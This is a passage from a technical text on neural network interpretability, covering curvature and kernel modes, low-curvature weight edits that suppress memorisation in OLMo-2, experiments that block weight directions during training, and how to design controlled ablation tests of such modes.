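A related count, the effective dimensionality, uses the eigenvalues h_i of the Hessian. It equals Σ_i h_i/(h_i + z), where z is a positive constant, so directions with much less curvature than z add little to the sum. It has the same form as the sum of learnabilities, with z in place of κ. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, describe it as the number of dimensions of parameter space that the data determine. They use it to explain why networks with more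 weights than data points can still generalise, and relate it to how much functions vary across the loss surface. They study the Hessian rather than the eNTK, but the two are closely connected in a well-fitted network with squared loss.

A network may still need its weak directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed low-curvature parts of the weights of the language model OLMo-2 7B and tested what it could still do. They used K-FAC, the same kind of layer-by-layer approximation to the curvature that Porrello and colleagues used, so this result does not concern the eNTK either.

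For each feed-forward weight matrix W, Merullo and colleagues estimated the covariances of the incoming activations and the backpropagated gradients from about 20 million tokens of text. Let q_j be the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, with eigenvalues α_j, and p_i those of the gradient covariance, with eigenvalues γ_i. Each pair gives a weight direction p_i q_j^T with approximate curvature γ_i α_j. The matrix is a sum of such parts:

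W = Σ_ij C_ij p_i q_j^T, with C_ij = p_i^T W q_j.

The edit keeps the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen fraction of the total curvature, and sets the other coefficients to zero. For example, if the γ values are 9 and 1 and the α values are 4 and 1, the four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1. Keeping 90% of the total means keeping the first two pairs.

Text the model had memorised relied more on the low-curvature parts. At the feed-forward input of layer 22, the bottom half of the activation eigenvectors, ordered by curvature, responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Merullo and colleagues reconcile this with earlier work that links memorised examples to high curvature. They explain that each memorised example has high curvature along its own directions, which differ between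 examples and so have low curvature on average. With 1,000 examples, a direction with a curvature of 100 on one example and zero on the rest has an average of 0.1, compared with 1 for a direction with a curvature of 1 on every example.

Deleting the low-curvature parts suppressed verbatim recitation. The edit worked about as well as BalancedSubnet, a supervised method, on the passages BalancedSubnet targets, and it suppressed far more of the other memorised text. The edited model also predicted ordinary text better than the one BalancedSubnet produced. But the edit consistently harmed arithmetic and factual recall. The model could still answer questions about facts supplied in the prompt, and its general logical reasoning was preserved and sometimes improved.

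Describing a network by its leading modes may therefore miss an ability that few inputs require, because that ability may lie in the part of the spectrum that the analysis discards. The experiment is less informative about single directions, because it deletes a large part of each matrix at once. Arithmetic might also be unusually sensitive to any damage, but Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence against that explanation, since tasks whose data activated the deleted parts more strongly also lost more performance.

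### Blocking directions during training

Projecting a mode out of the updates changes what the network can learn. If v_i comes from the current Jacobian, the change in the outputs becomes

Δf ≈ −η (K − λ_i u_i u_i^T) g,

so the error along u_i stops shrinking, to first order. As the network changes, however, other weight directions may become able to produce the same pattern. An experimenter can keep blocking the original direction, which tests whether that particular direction is necessary, or recompute v_i as training goes on, which tests whether the pattern is. With an optimiser such as Adam, the projection has to come after the optimiser has rescaled the gradient, because rescaling can bring the blocked direction back.

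Interest in such experiments comes partly from a finding about the Hessian. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that after a short period of training the gradient lies mostly in the span of a few top Hessian eigenvectors, as many as there are classes. They suggested that learning might happen mostly in that subspace. Song, Ahn and Yun questioned this in a 2024 paper titled *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*

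An example with two weights shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. Let the loss be ½(100x² + y²), with x = 0.05 and y = 1. The gradient is (5, 1), so 96% of its squared length lies along the steep direction x. But the loss is 0.125 along x and 0.5 along y, so 80% of the remaining loss comes from the flat direction y. Training only along x could remove at most a fifth of the loss, and the rest could still be removed with x blocked. Likewise, the gradient's component along a kernel mode v_i is s_i (u_i · g), so a large s_i can make it large even when little error remains along that mode.

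*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) restricted training to chosen subspaces, following Song and colleagues. It took the directions from the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial weights, a different matrix from both the Hessian and the eNTK. Training confined to the "bulk" of these directions made no progress. Training reached nearly the usual test loss within a subspace of about 750 directions in which it amplifies differences in the initial weights, and also within one of about 1,000 directions in which it shrinks them. Since training can succeed within either small subspace, neither appears to be necessary, and blocking only one could make it look unimportant.

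### Blocking directions in an induction task

*Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) reports the experiment closest to removing eNTK modes. Its modes are singular vectors of the recorded weight updates, which combine parameter directions of the kernels at different times. If the kernel stays constant and gradient descent removes an error of size c_i along mode i, the weights move a distance c_i/s_i along v_i. The weights therefore move further along weak modes for the same change in output, so ranking directions by how far the weights moved can give a different order from ranking them by their effect on the outputs.

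Honarvar trained a transformer with 13,472 weights to find an earlier occurrence of the last token in a short sequence and output the token that followed it. The network trained on 864 of the 1,080 possible sequences. Honarvar saved the weights every ten steps, decomposed the 1,000 updates into directions and ranked the directions by their effect on the outputs. Honarvar then retrained the network from the same initial weights, projecting the top one, three or five directions out of every gradient.

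One control blocked directions along which the weights had moved a similar amount but with less effect on the outputs. Another shuffled the entries of the top directions within each weight array and flipped some of the entries' signs. This preserved each direction's length but changed which weights moved together. The table gives accuracy on the 216 held-out sequences, averaged over five random seeds.

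| Blocked directions | Step 7,000: one | Three | Five | Step 10,000: one | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Top directions | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 48.3% |
| Similar movement, less effect | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% | 93.2% | 93.7% | 98.0% |
| Shuffled top directions | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

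Blocking one direction out of 13,472 prevented the network from learning the task in the usual time. At step 7,000, the blocked networks' accuracy was close to 33%, the level expected from choosing at random among the three tokens in each sequence other than the repeated one.

The damage didn't grow steadily with the number of blocked directions. Accuracy was still rising slowly at the end, so the networks might have recovered with more training. The directions came from a completed run with the same initial weights. They were necessary for that run to follow its usual course, but another run might learn the task along different ones. The control with similar movement was designed to have less effect on the outputs. It shows that the amount of movement doesn't explain the damage, but any direction with an equally large effect on the outputs might be just as important.

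### Designing a decisive test

A test of eNTK modes has to measure an effect that the first-order formula doesn't already guarantee. Subtracting a "noun" mode from a language model will change the outputs on noun windows, because the mode is defined by a pattern over the data that picks out those windows. Evidence that the network uses the mode has to come from inputs outside the dataset, or from a behaviour such as choosing the right word.

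The prediction should also be selective. In Lin's one-layer Transformer, the key frequencies were 1 and 12. If both contribute equally, an answer that is off by d gets the score

cos(2πd/29) + cos(24πd/29).

The correct answer scores 2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 1.38. Removing frequency 12 from the final activations should reduce this gap from 0.62 to 0.02, and the highest-scoring wrong answers should then be those off by 1. Removing frequency 1 instead should reduce the gap by the same amount, but the highest-scoring wrong answers should then be those off by 12. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce both results.

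Accuracy alone could miss this effect, since the correct answer still has the highest score after either edit. Measuring only the scores could also mislead. Honarvar used 20 of 50 update directions to reconstruct how the outputs of the language model Pythia-70M had changed since initialisation. The reconstruction explained 97% of the variation in the logits, but its top token differed from the trained model's in every test context. Experiments should therefore measure both the scores and which answer ranks first.

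The modes may need some preparation first. The five leading modes of the Transformer's unembedding kernel mix both frequencies with a constant. If u is a unit pattern inside their span, the shortest weight change that subtracts an amount A of it from the outputs is

Δw = −A Σ_i [(u_i · u) / s_i] v_i.

In the output layer, principal components of the activations give the same directions as the kernel's modes, so a successful test there would support the feature without showing that the kernel adds anything. To show that it does, the test has to use a layer where the backpropagated gradients vary between inputs, as in Gemma-3-270M, and compare the modes with principal components from the same layer.

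The usual control, a random direction of the same length, is too weak. A random unit direction changes the outputs by an average squared amount of tr K/p. In a network with 100 million weights, a mode that accounts for 10% of the trace produces a root-mean-square change about 3,000 times as large. Honarvar's shuffled directions had no visible effect, which is consistent with this calculation. A fairer control combines other leading parameter directions at random and scales the step until the outputs change by the same total amount.

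Measuring the loss on unrelated tasks shows whether removing a mode harms only the task associated with it. For the infinitive mode in Gemma, the experimenter would measure the loss on new windows that call for an infinitive, on windows that end in "to" but continue with another kind of word, and on windows with unrelated labels such as past tense.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind on an image transformer, using modes from sparse autoencoders instead of a kernel. Removing modes derived from each component's contribution to the output hurt the target class more than other classes. In the deeper half of the network, removing modes derived from activations hurt other classes more than the target class. A mode that responds strongly to a class can therefore be a poor guide to what the network needs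 to recognise it.

The last check is for backup mechanisms. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing a feature that responded to one name lowered that name's lead over the other by an average of 0.67 logits when it was the correct answer, and had almost no effect on other sentences. Yet the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts after fifteen such features were removed together, so the group was not necessary even though each feature contributed to the answer.

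The step-size measurements can help detect such backups. The Jacobian is the derivative of the final output, so the first-order prediction already includes any compensation by later layers that is proportional to the edit. If a backup takes over only after a large change, the actual loss would be smaller than predicted as c grows. The experimenter can then recompute the kernel after the edit, look for other directions that produce the same pattern, and remove them together with the original.

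Removing a mode can show that it is necessary on the tested inputs, and adding it can show that it is sufficient to produce the behaviour in a given context. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same distinction between ablation and steering. Moving the weights by +c v_i and by −c v_i tests both. If the mode carries the feature, one sign should weaken the predicted behaviour and the other should strengthen it, including on inputs not used to compute the mode.
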